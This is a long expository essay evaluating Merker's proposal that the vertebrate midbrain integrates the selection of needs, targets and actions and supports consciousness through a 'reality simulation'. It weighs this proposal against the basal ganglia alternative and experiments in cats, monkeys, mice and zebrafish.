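Like Merker's arbiter, the Imc is a small inhibitory region outside the tectum that has its own map and controls the competition among the tectum's cells. These findings make it much more credible that the midbrain can select among rival signals. But the Imc is a different nucleus from the zona incerta, and the rivals are stimuli at different places. The findings about owls' attention therefore support the target corner of the triangle, but they don't show that hunger competes with thirst in the same circuit.

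Merker's proposal for the zona incerta is still a sketch when measured against the six tasks. It includes inhibition between competitors, possibly through a winner-take-all network, but he doesn't specify how strong the inhibition is or whether a signal also inhibits itself. The internal wiring he proposes may also be inefficient. Mysore and Kothari consider it inefficient to give every pair of options a separate copy of the circuit, and they describe a more efficient design in which a few inhibitory cells each serve many pairs. The connections in Merker's version are short, which reduces the resources they need, but their number still grows roughly with the square of the number of competitors.

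A bigger gap is the lack of a common scale for comparing signals. The zona incerta receives signals about sight, sound, balance, touch, movement and emotion. Mutual inhibition would let the most active signal win, but this would be a good choice only if the brain had already adjusted the signals' strengths to reflect what matters to the animal. An arbiter such as the zona incerta therefore depends on a common scale and can't replace it.

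### The case for the basal ganglia

Tony Prescott and Mark Humphries, in their 2007 commentary on Merker's article, agreed that structures below the cortex integrate behaviour, but they saw "no compelling reason" to treat the zona incerta as the central arbiter or the colliculus as the selector of targets. They attributed both roles to the basal ganglia.

They based this mainly on the inhibition from the substantia nigra, which they described as a veto. Cells in the substantia nigra fire steadily, which prevents the colliculus from starting a movement. When the striatum receives strong enough input about a stimulus, it inhibits the relevant cells, so they stop inhibiting the colliculus and the animal turns. On this account, the basal ganglia determine whether the animal looks at a flash of light that the colliculus has detected.

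Prescott and Humphries also thought the basal ganglia received more information than the zona incerta. The colliculus sends signals through the thalamus to the striatum, which also receives signals from the cortex and from regions involved in emotion. Without this wider context, the colliculus would turn the animal towards any sufficiently strong stimulus, however uninteresting. The circuitry of the basal ganglia is much the same throughout, as one would expect if they perform a single operation for many parts of the brain. The circuitry of the zona incerta is less uniform, and some evidence suggested that it adjusts incoming sensory signals to the animal's level of arousal.

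Prescott and Humphries proposed another candidate below the midbrain, the core of the hindbrain's reticular formation. They suggested that it organises the some coordinated behaviour still seen in newborn rats and in rats whose brainstem has been cut off from the forebrain. Its cells form a row of clusters that earlier anatomists compared to a stack of poker chips. In their computer simulations, each cluster stood for a component of an action, and the network combined compatible components while suppressing incompatible ones. If they are right, some selection takes place after signals have passed the bottleneck.

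Later experiments support the idea that the substantia nigra influences orienting, though not always by vetoing it. *Bidirectional Control of Orienting Behavior by the Substantia Nigra Pars Reticulata* found that exciting and inhibiting its cells turned the head in opposite directions. In *Correlates of head-fixed orienting movements in mouse superior colliculus and substantia nigra*, Doykos, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) studied what the two structures did while mice, with their heads held still, turned a wheel with their forepaws to bring a bright bar to the centre of a screen.

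Of the 120 nigral cells whose activity changed during movement, 105 became more active, and collicular cells mostly did too. If the substantia nigra works by releasing the colliculus, most nigral cells should instead become less active as a movement begins. The researchers also examined 2,724 pairs of cells, one from each structure. After allowing for both cells' responses to movement, they found no pair in which one cell's activity reliably fell as the other's rose. They concluded that the substantia nigra adjusts activity in the colliculus without strongly suppressing it.

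This weakens the veto as a general rule but doesn't refute it. Much of the original evidence came from monkeys moving their eyes, a different task from turning a wheel. Doykos and colleagues could also identify only 6 of 66 tested nigral cells as connecting to the colliculus, so many of their pairs may have had no direct link. Anatomy may also explain the result. According to *The Superior Colliculus*, nigral fibres reach both excitatory and inhibitory cells in the colliculus. Inhibiting an inhibitory cell can make its neighbours more active, so a nigral signal need not always reduce the colliculus's output.

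Doykos and colleagues also found that about half of the nigral cells (70 of 137) fired differently before a trial depending on whether the previous trial had brought a reward. The signal from the substantia nigra therefore seems to carry information about value as well as actions, which makes two corners of the triangle harder to separate.

### Merker's reply

Merker replied that Prescott and Humphries had misread the triangle by taking its corners to be the hypothalamus, the periaqueductal gray and the colliculus, with the zona incerta selecting actions. He said he had placed the hypothalamus and the periaqueductal gray together at the corner for needs and assigned action selection to the basal ganglia. He accepted some of the blame because his article had partly mixed the argument that the upper brainstem has final control over behaviour with the argument that the selection triangle is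 a mechanism of consciousness.

Merker explained that the triangle takes the result of action selection as one of its three inputs and adds only a final bias to behaviour. In this version, the zona incerta selects among the signals competing to shape that bias.

Merker still didn't accept that the basal ganglia dominate. The midbrain receives information from many sources besides the cortex, and urgent signals can sometimes override the forebrain, as in his example of the stung macaque. Several excitatory inputs together might overcome the inhibition from both the substantia nigra and the zona incerta. He added that the striatum of early vertebrates lacked the modern kind of output through the substantia nigra and worked partly through the ventral thalamus, from which the zona incerta of mammals derives. He wrote that nobody knew how the two sources of inhibition interacted, and that looking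 for a single controlling structure in such a densely connected region might be a mistake.

The wiring partly supports this last point. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes the deep layers of the colliculus as receiving input from almost the entire brain. These layers also send signals to thalamic nuclei that supply the basal ganglia. The colliculus and the basal ganglia can therefore influence each other before the animal moves, and their ranking might change from one situation to the next.

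The reply removes the direct conflict, since the triangle can exist even if the basal ganglia select actions, but it also leaves the triangle with a smaller role. If the basal ganglia already weigh needs and context, as Prescott and Humphries argued, they may achieve some of the savings that Merker attributes to the triangle. He would then have to show that the colliculus adds something to the selection made in the basal ganglia. He did not identify any cells that carry the bias.

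## Experiments on whether the midbrain makes the choice

Tracing fibres can show that signals about needs, targets and actions reach the same tissue. To find out whether that tissue makes a choice, researchers have to interfere with it and see whether the animal chooses differently. For decades they have damaged, cooled, silenced and electrically stimulated the colliculus. Most of this work was done in cats and monkeys and concerns the choice of targets. The evidence about needs comes largely from fish and mice.

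### The Sprague effect

Removing the visual cortex from one side of a cat's brain makes the cat seem blind to everything in the opposite half of its visual field, a condition called hemianopia. James Sprague showed in *Interaction of cortex and superior colliculus in mediation of visually guided behavior* (1966) that a second injury could reverse this blindness, which researchers had considered permanent and blamed on the loss of the cortex alone. If a cat had stopped responding to things on its left after losing the right visual cortex, removing the left superior colliculus made it respond to them again. Cutting the fibres that join the two colliculi also worked.

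Sprague concluded that the right colliculus, although undamaged, had stopped working properly. The left colliculus went on inhibiting it, and the second operation removed this inhibition. Some of the inhibition comes from the substantia nigra. According to *Disinhibition of the superior colliculus restores orienting to visual stimuli*, destroying the nigra on the side opposite the cortical damage restores orienting too. Merker notes that the nigra's fibres cross the brain through the same bundle that joins the colliculi.

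*Functional circuitry underlying visual neglect* supports this explanation with measurements of sugar uptake, which indicates how active a brain region is. Damaging or cooling one side of the cats' cortex raised activity in the intermediate and deep layers of the opposite colliculus. When the cats recovered, this activity fell to normal or below. The opposite cortex showed no such changes, so the two sides of the brain seem to suppress each other in the midbrain.

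The effect supports Merker's warning that we can't work out what the cortex does just from what an animal can no longer do after losing it. But the cats recover only part of their vision. They can turn towards and approach moving things, but they can't tell patterns apart.

The second intervention doesn't have to be in the midbrain either. In *Removal of two halves restores the whole*, Lomber and Payne (1996) cooled parts of cats' brains, which switches tissue off only while it is cold. When they cooled a patch of visual cortex on one side, the cats ignored the opposite half of their visual field. Cooling the matching patch on the other side as well largely restored their orienting. Likewise, cooling one colliculus made the cats ignore half of the field, and cooling both largely reversed this.

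*Restoration of visual orienting into a cortically blind hemifield by reversible deactivation* (2002) extends the result to permanent damage. In two cats that had lost all the visual cortex on one side, cooling that patch in the surviving hemisphere restored orienting almost to normal, but cooling neighbouring areas had no effect. In a third cat, cooling the surface layers of the opposite colliculus also restored orienting. Sprague's midbrain lesion is therefore one of several ways to restore the balance between the two sides.

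Merker had predicted something similar to the finding that cats can still orient with both colliculi cooled, although the finding seems to count against his account. In his view, an animal without a colliculus should still find targets but choose among them less well. He cites monkeys with collicular damage that can still look at things but make a smaller variety of eye movements and are hard to distract. Testing only whether a cat turns towards something would miss much of these deficits.

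Dakos, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Interhemispheric visual competition after multisensory reversal of hemianopia*, did give their cats a choice. They removed all of the left visual cortex in three cats and waited about three months to confirm that the right half of the visual field stayed blind. They then trained the cats by presenting a light and a sound together on the blind side, a method already shown to restore the colliculus's responses to light without a second lesion. After seven weeks, the cats responded correctly to single lights on either side 89% to 95% of the time.

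Next, the researchers lit identical lights on both sides at once and rewarded the cats for approaching either. They expected the cats to prefer the side served by the intact visual cortex. One cat did, in 61.5% of trials, but the other two preferred the formerly blind side, in 60.6% and 85.5%. A cat can therefore choose a target over a competing one even when the hemisphere that normally processes the chosen target has no visual cortex. The colliculus is the obvious candidate for making this choice, although the cats still had the rest of their cortex, including the visual cortex on the other side.

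Primates seem to rely more heavily on the cortex. In mice, most of the eye's output cells send fibres to the colliculus, but in primates only about 5–10% do. In *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026) temporarily silenced the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex, in two macaques. Across 115 collicular cells that responded to images, the average response fell by 98%, from 43.3 spikes per second to 0.8. They also recorded 32 cells that fired during eye movements, and many of these also responded to images. Their firing during eye movements hardly changed overall, so the colliculus had not shut down.

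The researchers also looked for a Sprague effect. If inhibition from the opposite colliculus was causing the loss, silencing that colliculus should have restored the responses. They silenced it while recording 31 cells, and the responses did not return. Silencing the primary visual cortex also reduced the colliculus's responses, by 95% in one session when the silenced area covered the whole image.

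So it would be risky to assume that a primate's midbrain can do what a cat's can. But these monkeys' brains had no time to adapt, and Katz and colleagues point out that other researchers have recorded visual activity in the colliculi of monkeys with long-standing damage to the visual cortex. The colliculus could also need information from the cortex and still make the choice itself.

### Choosing a target or passing on a choice

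In 2007, Krauzlis asked whether the colliculus helps choose targets or only passes choices on. Robert McPeek and Edward Keller had already tested this in macaques in *Deficits in saccade target selection after inactivation of superior colliculus* (2004). The monkeys had to make a saccade, a fast jump of the eyes, to a target among distractors. After the researchers silenced a small part of the colliculus, the monkeys often looked at a distractor when the target appeared in the corresponding part of space. Control tasks ruled out simple problems with seeing or moving the eyes.

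Yet monkeys in this condition can still look at a target in the affected area when it appears alone, according to SUNY Optometry's *Saccade Target Selection*. This is hard to explain if the colliculus only passes on a finished choice, because the command should get through with or without distractors on the screen.

A competition inside the colliculus would explain it better. *Reversal of a distractor effect on saccade target selection* describes the errors as what a winner-take-all contest would produce if silencing the colliculus weakened everything in the affected area. Suppose a target has a strength of 10 and a distractor 8. If silencing takes 3 off the target, the distractor wins by 8 to 7, but the target would still be chosen if it were alone.

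This may also explain why silencing part of the colliculus makes monkeys look at distractors, while the monkeys Merker cites, which have collicular damage, are unusually hard to distract. A small injection puts one possible gaze target at a disadvantage, but more widespread damage could weaken the response to every new target, leaving the monkey's gaze where it already is.

Weak electrical stimulation has roughly the opposite effect to silencing. A current too small to move the eyes can bias a monkey towards a target at the location represented by the stimulated site. Merker also cites an experiment in which stimulating the part of the colliculus that represents the location of a change counteracted change blindness, the failure to notice a change in a scene.

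All these results could still reflect preparation for an eye movement. A later experiment with two monkeys separated choosing from looking. Each monkey stared at the middle of a screen, surrounded by four patches of moving dots, and a coloured ring marked the patch it had to judge. The dots in this patch then drifted in one direction for 160 milliseconds, while those in the diagonally opposite patch drifted in another direction as a decoy. The monkey had to report which way the marked dots had moved. In one version it answered with an eye movement, and in the other it pressed a button while keeping its eyes still.

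| Answer, in the eye-movement version | Before silencing | With the marked patch in the silenced area |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the marked patch | about 70% | about 20% |
| Matched the decoy | about 20% | about 70% |

The monkeys were reporting the motion in the decoy patch rather than guessing, since answers that matched neither patch did not become more common. The button version gave the same pattern. Making the marked motion as clear as possible didn't help, but the monkeys did about as well as before when the decoy patch contained no consistent motion. Silencing the colliculus therefore made them worse at ignoring misleading information, whether or not they had to move their eyes.

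In 2012 Alexandre Zénon and Krauzlis recorded from the visual cortex while they silenced the colliculus. Cells there normally respond more strongly to a stimulus that a monkey is attending to. They still did so during the silencing, even though the monkey's performance showed that its attention had suffered. The stronger cortical response was evidently not enough to determine the choice. But a broken relay between the cortex and the animal's response could produce the same result, so this experiment is weaker evidence against the conduit view than the difference between lone and competing targets.

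The colliculus also affects structures that might be expected to control it. The caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, has cells whose activity depends on what a monkey is attending to. *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* reports that this effect of attention required output from the colliculus in two macaques. Monkeys with a silenced colliculus may therefore do badly partly because their basal ganglia no longer distinguish the relevant stimulus from the others. This is a problem for any account in which the basal ganglia make the choice and the colliculus only carries it out, but it also means that some of the choosing may happen in the basal ganglia.

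Other regions also affect attention and target choice. Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis (2018), in *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention*, compared the colliculus with the frontal eye field, an area of the frontal cortex that also helps control gaze. Because the two structures differ in size and shape, the same injection would not affect both equally, so the researchers judged how strongly each injection had acted by how much it changed the monkeys' saccades. Silencing either structure could impair attention, but silencing the colliculus did so when the change in saccades was only half as large. *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* reports that silencing the dorsal pulvinar, part of the thalamus, slowed two monkeys when they chose targets on the side opposite the silenced area.

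### Decisions about what a stimulus is

Recent experiments have tested whether the colliculus also contributes to judgements about what a monkey is seeing. In 2021 Elizabeth Jun and colleagues trained monkeys to report the orientation of a changing pattern by moving their eyes to one side or the other. Silencing the colliculus on one side biased the monkeys' answers and changed their reaction times. The researchers fitted models of how evidence builds up before a decision, and found that the monkeys behaved as if the silencing had added a constant amount of evidence for one answer. The silencing therefore seems to have altered how the monkeys weighed the evidence as well as the movement that followed.

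In 2024 Barbara Peysakhovich and colleagues tested monkeys that had learned to sort visual patterns into categories. The monkeys did not need to move their eyes to report the answer. Cells in the colliculus distinguished the categories more strongly than cells in the parietal cortex, and about as early. When the researchers silenced the colliculus, the monkeys sorted the patterns much less accurately. If the colliculus only carried out eye movements, silencing it should have made little difference.

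But the parietal cortex may have been the wrong place to look for the start of the decision. Zhu, Shirhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Frontal Eye Field Leads a Distributed Oculomotor Circuit for Abstract Categorical Decisions*, recorded from three areas at once while monkeys sorted moving patterns under time pressure. Activity distinguished the categories first in the frontal eye field, then in the colliculus, and then in the parietal area. Silencing the frontal eye field impaired the monkeys' sorting and their choice of eye movement. At least for learned categories, the decision appears to begin in the frontal cortex before the colliculus becomes involved.

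The evidence on Krauzlis's question now suggests that the colliculus is one of several brain regions that help make the choice. Merker gave it a larger role, describing target selection as the brain's final output in that domain, with all other processes as preparation, and placing the colliculus at the "functional top". In monkeys, his description fits competition between visible targets better than judgements about categories, where the frontal cortex leads.

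### Hunger and threat

Monkeys in these experiments usually work for a small reward such as a drink. The researchers don't vary how much the monkeys need it, so the results provide little evidence about how needs affect the choice. To test that, an experimenter has to make an animal hungry, or frighten it, and look for a change in the midbrain.

In 2016 Alessandro Filosa and colleagues studied zebrafish larvae, which usually approach small moving objects as prey and avoid large ones as possible predators. Hunger shifted the larvae from avoidance towards approach and made more cells in the tectum respond to prey-like objects. The effect involved stress hormones and serotonin, a chemical messenger that acts widely in the brain.

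This is good evidence that a bodily need changes how the midbrain responds to possible targets, as Merker's account requires. But the route is less direct than the hypothalamic fibres in his diagram. A hormone can make the whole tectum more responsive to prey without hunger being compared with anything else.

In 2018, Dominic Evans and colleagues showed mice expanding dark spots, which resemble an approaching predator, and varied how conspicuous the spots were. The mice were more likely to flee from more conspicuous spots, and they fled faster. Excitatory cells in the deep layers of the colliculus reflected the strength of the threat, whereas excitatory cells in the periaqueductal gray became active only when the mouse escaped.

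The connection from the colliculus to the periaqueductal gray explains how a graded threat becomes a decision to run. It is weak and unreliable, so a little activity in the colliculus has no effect on the periaqueductal gray. When the threat is strong, cells in the colliculus excite one another and keep firing, and the connection strengthens briefly with use. Together these effects push the periaqueductal gray past its threshold, and the mouse flees. When the researchers blocked the connection, the mice no longer escaped normally.

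This experiment shows the midbrain making a decision more clearly than any other here, and at the site where Merker places the link between targets and motivation. But the decision is only whether to act on a single threat. A mouse deciding whether to leave its food also has to compare the danger with its hunger, so something would have to raise the threshold when the mouse was starving and lower it when it was well fed.

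Hunger can suppress other needs before any signal reaches the colliculus. In 2016 Joseph Burnett and colleagues studied a group of hypothalamic cells that drive feeding in mice, and found that hunger could suppress thirst, anxiety, innate fear and interest in other mice, but often only when the mouse could reach food. This resembles Tyrrell's improved drive formula, in which a need gains influence when the animal can see a way to satisfy it.

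The result supports Merker's claim that needs and opportunities have to interact, but it weakens his reasons for putting that interaction in the colliculus. The feeding cells responded when food appeared, and also when the mouse investigated another mouse. Some information about the surroundings therefore affects the ranking of needs inside the hypothalamus. The colliculus may receive a ranking that already takes into account what is available, and add only the details of place and movement.

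### The zona incerta in action

Merker cites a 1979 experiment in which damage to the zona incerta caused no obvious deficit, so it did not show what the region does. Researchers can now switch particular cells on and off in a moving mouse, and the effects are much more striking.

In 2019 Zheng-dong Zhao and colleagues reported that inhibitory cells in the zona incerta combine sensory signals from prey and that activating these cells drives mice to hunt. In 2021 Mehran Ahmadlou and colleagues found that inhibitory cells in the inner part of the zona incerta are essential to a mouse's decision to investigate an object or another mouse. The frontal cortex sends the signal to start exploring. The mouse's motivation to investigate then adjusts that signal in the zona incerta, which inhibits the periaqueductal gray.

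These results confirm that the region helps determine what an animal does next. They also support one feature of Merker's scheme, since inhibition from the zona incerta affects behaviour through the midbrain.

These experiments fit Merker's idea of an arbiter less well. An arbiter should favour whichever signal is strongest, so activating it should not consistently produce one kind of behaviour, but activity in particular cells promoted hunting or investigation. The zona incerta might contain several groups of cells, each promoting one activity, that compete with one another as Merker's diagram suggests. To check this, experimenters could activate the hunting and investigating cells together and see whether one group suppresses the other.

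### Three choices in one animal

Experiments on the basal ganglia come closer to linking all three choices. In *A distinct circuit for biasing visual perceptual decisions*, Cover, Elliott and colleagues (2025) trained mice to detect a change in a visual stimulus. They then used light to activate cells at the back of the striatum, which receives signals from the visual cortex. This biased the mice's decisions, and the size of the bias depended on what was on the screen, the timing and the reward the mice expected. Activating the cells also quickly changed activity in the colliculus.

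The experiment combines a visible stimulus, an action and something like value, but expected reward is not a need. A mouse can expect a large reward when it isn't thirsty, and with only one kind of reward it has no reason to rank drinking against eating. Cover and colleagues also activated a second part of the striatum that receives visual signals. This mostly affected different collicular cells, and in the opposite direction. The basal ganglia therefore send the colliculus more than one signal, which makes it harder to treat them as a single corner of the triangle.

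A signal about the body's state may reach the colliculus without influencing the choice. Johnston and Smith (2026), in *Brain-wide arousal signals are segregated from movement planning in the superior colliculus*, found that the macaque colliculus keeps signals about arousal apart from those used to plan movements. This separation could help a monkey aim its eyes accurately whether it is drowsy or alert. Hunger signals might behave differently from arousal signals. But Merker's argument from anatomy assumes that signals arriving in the same tissue affect one another, and the arousal and movement-planning signals largely don't.

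The review *Collicular circuits supporting the perceptual, motor and cognitive demands of ethological environments* takes a more favourable view. It notes that when an animal is performing a task, the movement that the colliculus commands can be independent of the stimulus, serving the animal's goal even when something else is conspicuous. The reviewers take this as evidence that internal states and recent experience guide the colliculus's output. A trained goal differs from a bodily need, so their conclusion is easier to accept for recent experience than for internal states such as hunger.

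The zebrafish experiment probably comes closest to testing the full triangle, because hunger changed both the tectum's response to an object and the choice between approaching and avoiding it. It did not test the part of Merker's proposal that depends on the body's position and heading. The other experiments mostly support links between two corners of the triangle, such as threat and escape in mice, or hunger and the presence of food. The claim that all three choices constrain one another in the colliculus is still an inference from these separate links and the anatomy.

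The inference could be tested, because Merker's account predicts that hunger will make an animal more willing to turn round for food, by an amount that depends on how far it has to turn and what else is in front of it. If this calculation happens in the colliculus, then blocking the colliculus's input about the animal's needs should leave a hungry animal able to eat, see and turn, but its hunger should no longer affect how far it will turn for food.

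## From a selection mechanism to experience

A mechanism could combine needs, targets and actions without any experience. Even if an experiment showed that the colliculus works out how far a hungry animal should turn for food, it wouldn't show that the animal feels hungry or sees the food. Merker therefore also proposes that the midbrain joins the three choices using a running model of the animal's body and surroundings, and that the structure of this model makes the animal conscious.

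### How movement disturbs the senses

Merker worked on part of this idea in *The liabilities of mobility* (2005), before he proposed the selection triangle. He compared the information that enters consciousness with the information that stays out. People experience a stable world in which they can act. They aren't aware of the processing that extracts this world from the signals of moving sense organs on a swivelling, jointed body, or of the thousands of muscle movements they make in pursuing a goal. Merker concluded that consciousness arose to solve problems of decision-making in mobile animals with centralised brains. A commentary on the paper, *Evolutionary pressures and a stable world for animals and robots*, explored what this would mean for artificial agents as well as animals.

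An example with invented numbers shows the problem. An animal turns its head 20° to the right without moving its eyes in their sockets, while a rock stays still and a beetle crawls. The directions in the table are relative to the animal's nose.

| Object | Before the turn | After the turn | Apparent shift | Shift after correcting for the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30° right | 10° right | 20° left | None |
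| Beetle | 40° right | 25° right | 15° left | 5° right |

Both objects seem to move left, the rock further than the beetle. If the brain adds back the 20° turn, it can work out that only the beetle moved, and to the right.

Eyes make the problem worse because they also move within the head. Reflexes driven by the organs of balance turn the eyes in the opposite direction to the head and then quickly reset them, which limits blurring to brief moments. The brain still has to correct for where the eyes end up.

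### A body inside a world

In his 2007 article, Merker calls the brain's solution an "analog reality simulation". "Analog" means that positions in a neural map stand for positions in space, as they do on a paper map, so the brain doesn't have to describe them in symbols. The simulation represents the present state of the world, the body and its needs as accurately as the species can manage. It doesn't include imagining other courses of action, which he thinks depends on additional brain structures.

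In this simulation, a map of the body moves inside a map of the world, which the brain holds steady by correcting for the animal's movements. The two maps share one coordinate system, and the animal's needs bias what happens in it. Merker calls the origin of this system the ego-center and places it in the head of the modelled body, near the eyes.

This position keeps the corrections simple, because eyes and heads mostly rotate. When an observer rotates on the spot, the direction of every stationary object changes by the same angle and its distance stays the same, so one correction works for the whole scene. The eyes and neck turn around slightly different points, so Merker claims only that one correction works to a first approximation.

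Merker then proposes that people live inside such a simulation. The body and world they experience are the modelled ones, their feelings are the needs that bias the model, and the ego-center is the position they occupy when they are conscious. He thinks this explains why experience is always asymmetric, in that a person perceives a tree from a particular position without the tree perceiving them. The ego-center is only the point from which everything else has a direction and a distance, so it doesn't require self-awareness.

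### The view from behind the nose

Merker finds evidence for the simulation in ordinary vision. *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self* (2013) describes the physiologist Ewald Hering's procedure for finding the point from which a person seems to look. The person fixes their gaze on several places in turn and places pins along each line of sight. The lines, when extended backwards, meet at a single point in the middle of the head, about 4 to 5 centimetres behind the bridge of the nose.

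An observer at that point would see only the tissue at the front of the skull. Yet people seem to look out through a single clear opening where the upper face should be. Touch has no such gap, as anyone can check by running a finger across their forehead. Merker infers that the head people experience is part of the model, and that the brain leaves out part of the face to join the visible world to the visible body.

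Merker also suggests an exercise in which you look at a distant object and, without moving your eyes, shift your attention back along the line of sight. Your attention passes over nearer and nearer things until it reaches the shadowy edge of the eye socket. One step further back you find nothing, and after another step your attention is at the back of your head, already moving away from you again. Merker argues that this gap is the place you are attending from, which can't appear in experience, just as an eye can't see itself. He thinks the philosopher David Hume was looking for this place when he searched his mind for a self and found only perceptions.

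The measurement is good evidence that the brain constructs a point of view. But it doesn't show where in the brain this happens, and it comes from people with a working cortex. The brain could also judge directions from a point behind the eyes without modelling a head that has an opening in it. Even if the brain models such a head, something else might be needed to make the model conscious.

### Why suffocation is felt

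Merker uses breathing to explain why some needs become conscious and others don't. The brain regulates breathing unconsciously while blood gases stay within normal limits. If they go far outside those limits, the person feels panic and suffocation. Breathing harder may then not be enough, and the person may have to act on their surroundings, perhaps by clearing a blocked airway or climbing out of a pit full of carbon dioxide. So the need for air has to influence the choice of targets and actions.

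Hunger and thirst fit the same pattern, since an animal can satisfy them only by finding and consuming food or water. Even a vague discomfort in the gut may be useful if it stops the animal from eating more of whatever caused it. None of these feelings requires sophisticated thought, which supports Merker's view that consciousness could have evolved before advanced cognition.

The example makes it plausible that feeling is linked to action, but it doesn't explain why feeling should be involved at all. A brain could keep blood gases out of the competition for behaviour until they became dangerous and then give them priority, without any experience of panic. Some choices about the outside world also remain unconscious. People shift their gaze every few hundred milliseconds, and Merker himself notes that they have no conscious access to the decisions that direct it. The need to choose a target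 and an action is therefore not enough to make the process of choosing conscious, although the result may be.

### The argument in steps

Merker doesn't set out his argument as a list, but it can be reconstructed like this:

1. An animal saves time and effort by choosing its needs, targets and actions together.
2. To make these savings, its brain needs a reality simulation, in which a body map sits inside a stabilised world map around an ego-center, biased by needs.
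3. The vertebrate midbrain contains such a simulation.
4. Human experience has the same structure.
5. Anything with this structure is conscious because of the structure itself.

If all five premises are true, vertebrates have been conscious since long before the mammalian cortex evolved. Premises 3 and 5 alone are enough for this conclusion. The others are meant to explain why the simulation evolved and why anyone should connect it with consciousness.

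The savings in premise 1 are plausible, although nobody has measured them in a real animal. Premise 2 is more doubtful, because a simple score can also combine the three choices. The thirsty animal in the earlier example could calculate such a score from a short list of its targets' distances and directions. After turning 20° to the right, it could correct for its own movement by subtracting 20° from each direction, without needing a panoramic world or a modelled body.

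Merker's best answer is his "hunch" that any creature or device that moved around as well as a vertebrate, using no more neural resources, would need a reality simulation. A list works for three stationary targets, but it might become unwieldy with dozens of moving objects, obstacles between them and a body that has to fit through the gaps. A map could represent all of these at once. But Merker doesn't compare the resources the two methods would require.

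The colliculus provides some support for premise 3. Its maps of different senses line up, and Merker cites evidence that it receives the signals needed to correct for movement. The evidence for the nested body map and the ego-center is weaker. Merker acknowledges that coordinates in the brainstem seem to move with the eyes, and he infers that their origin lies in the head of a modelled body. He also cites work by David Philipona and colleagues, who showed mathematically how to separate body from world, but Merker has no formal model of the midbrain simulation.

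Premise 4 fits human vision well, as the pin measurements show. But sharing a structure with experience doesn't make something an experience, since a landscape painting also has a viewpoint.

### Could the same simulation run unconsciously?

Merker calls premise 5 the key to his proposal. He writes that the nested arrangement is conscious "by virtue of that very arrangement itself", however simple its contents. His reason is that the arrangement places a subject, meaning the ego-center under the influence of needs, in the presence of something other than itself. He regards this one-sided relation as the main sign of consciousness.

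The psychiatrist Ralf-Peter Behrendt, in a commentary on the 2007 article, agreed that the colliculus implements a form of reality simulation and that the world people experience is also a simulation, but he thought it unjustified to conclude that the collicular simulation is itself conscious. The thalamus and cortex might still have to take part for its contents to become conscious. The midbrain could then guide behaviour unconsciously, and consciousness would matter only when an impulse had to be delayed or modified in light of past experience.

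In support, Behrendt noted that much purposeful behaviour is unconscious and that people with blindsight can respond to things they report not seeing. Dreams and hallucinations can be vivid without coming from the outside world, and he doubted that changes in these experiences match changes in the colliculus. He also questioned the ego-center. People with schizophrenia sometimes feel that an outside force controls their actions, which suggested to him that the division between self and world isn't built into experience. He thought this division arises from the urges that drive behaviour.

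Merker answered most of these points. His account allows for many unconscious processes in the cortex, the basal ganglia, the cerebellum and other parts of the midbrain. The contents of dreams come from the thalamus and cortex, but the colliculus also changes with the stages of sleep, so it probably takes part in dreaming. He added that the ego-center isn't a feeling of being oneself. This weakens the argument from schizophrenia, because a patient who feels controlled by someone else still has that experience from a point of view.

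These replies show that the simulation could be conscious, but not that it has to be. Behrendt could accept Merker's view that consciousness depends on a working neural mechanism and still deny that the midbrain simulation is such a mechanism.

A ship's navigation display can place a model of the ship inside a stabilised map of the sea and mark nearby dangers. Suppose engineers connected it to an autopilot that chose a course by weighing fuel, distance and the risk of collision. The combined system would have much of the structure Merker describes, but most people would doubt that it experienced the sea. Merker could reply that it lacks some essential detail, such as the right kind of ego-center, but he would then have to explain why experience depends on that detail. Or he could accept that a complete version would be conscious, which fits his statement that the format matters and the material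 does not.

Merker didn't expect readers to accept the claim on his word alone, and he thought the question was unlikely to be settled soon because it depends partly on what people mean by consciousness. His case for premise 5 is essentially that the simulation fits the broad outline of human sensory experience. That fit is a reason to investigate the simulation, but it is far from enough to rule out an unconscious version.

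An appeal to evolution doesn't explain why Merker's simulation would be conscious. If it saves effort, natural selection would favour it either way. Proposals that give consciousness other functions also date its origin very differently. In *No consciousness without continents*, MacIver and Dombeck discuss Fleming and Michel's proposal that consciousness separates the real from the hypothetical. On this view, the separation became essential on land, where an animal faces many more possible futures. A lamprey would have much less use for it, whereas in Merker's account consciousness would already be useful to a lamprey. MacIver and Dombeck point out that Fleming and Michel's proposal leaves conscious planning unexplained. Merker's simulation doesn't explain it either, since he treats imagining alternatives as a later addition.

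The philosophers de Weerd and Dung (2025) suggest that evolutionary considerations can be foundational to generating hypotheses about consciousness. Merker's argument from mobility works well for this purpose because it gives researchers a specific structure to look for. They would need other evidence to show that an animal with this structure has experiences.

### How the proposal changed in 2013

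In 2007, Merker located a simple version of the simulation in the midbrain and said that the cortex and thalamus elaborate its contents. Merker's 2013 paper starts from the human cortex and follows its signals downwards. About 20 billion cortical neurons can influence behaviour only through roughly 100,000 motor neurons. Every area of the cortex has large cells in its fifth layer that send signals down to other parts of the brain. Merker calls this system of descending fibres the "efference cascade".

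Merker believes that the cortex works with probabilities and that there are reasons for it not to settle on a single interpretation too early. For example, a hypothetical animal that both sees and hears something has to decide whether it is 10° or 20° to the right.

| Evidence | 10° right | 20° right |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 60% | 40% |
| Hearing | 20% | 80% |
| Both combined | 27% | 73% |

Each entry in the last row is the product of the two probabilities for that direction, rescaled so that the row adds up to 100%. This assumes that the two senses make independent errors. If the visual system had settled on 10° straight away, the brain would have lost the information that makes 20° the better answer.

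The brain has to settle on an answer before it can act. Merker calls the result its "global best estimate", a single, constantly updated version of the animal's sensory, motivational and motor circumstances. He proposes that people experience this estimate as their body and the world around them, while the probabilities that lead up to it remain unconscious.

Merker then looks for a structure below the cortex that could hold the estimate. The human colliculus probably has about 5 million neurons, which should be enough. He estimates that a few million could represent all the senses, and about 164,000 picture elements would cover everything one eye can see in black and white. But people experience a colourful, detailed, three-dimensional world, which the colliculus seems unable to represent. Its cells respond to coloured patches without distinguishing their colours, and they lose much of the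 detail in the signals they receive from the cortex. The evidence that they represent depth is weak.

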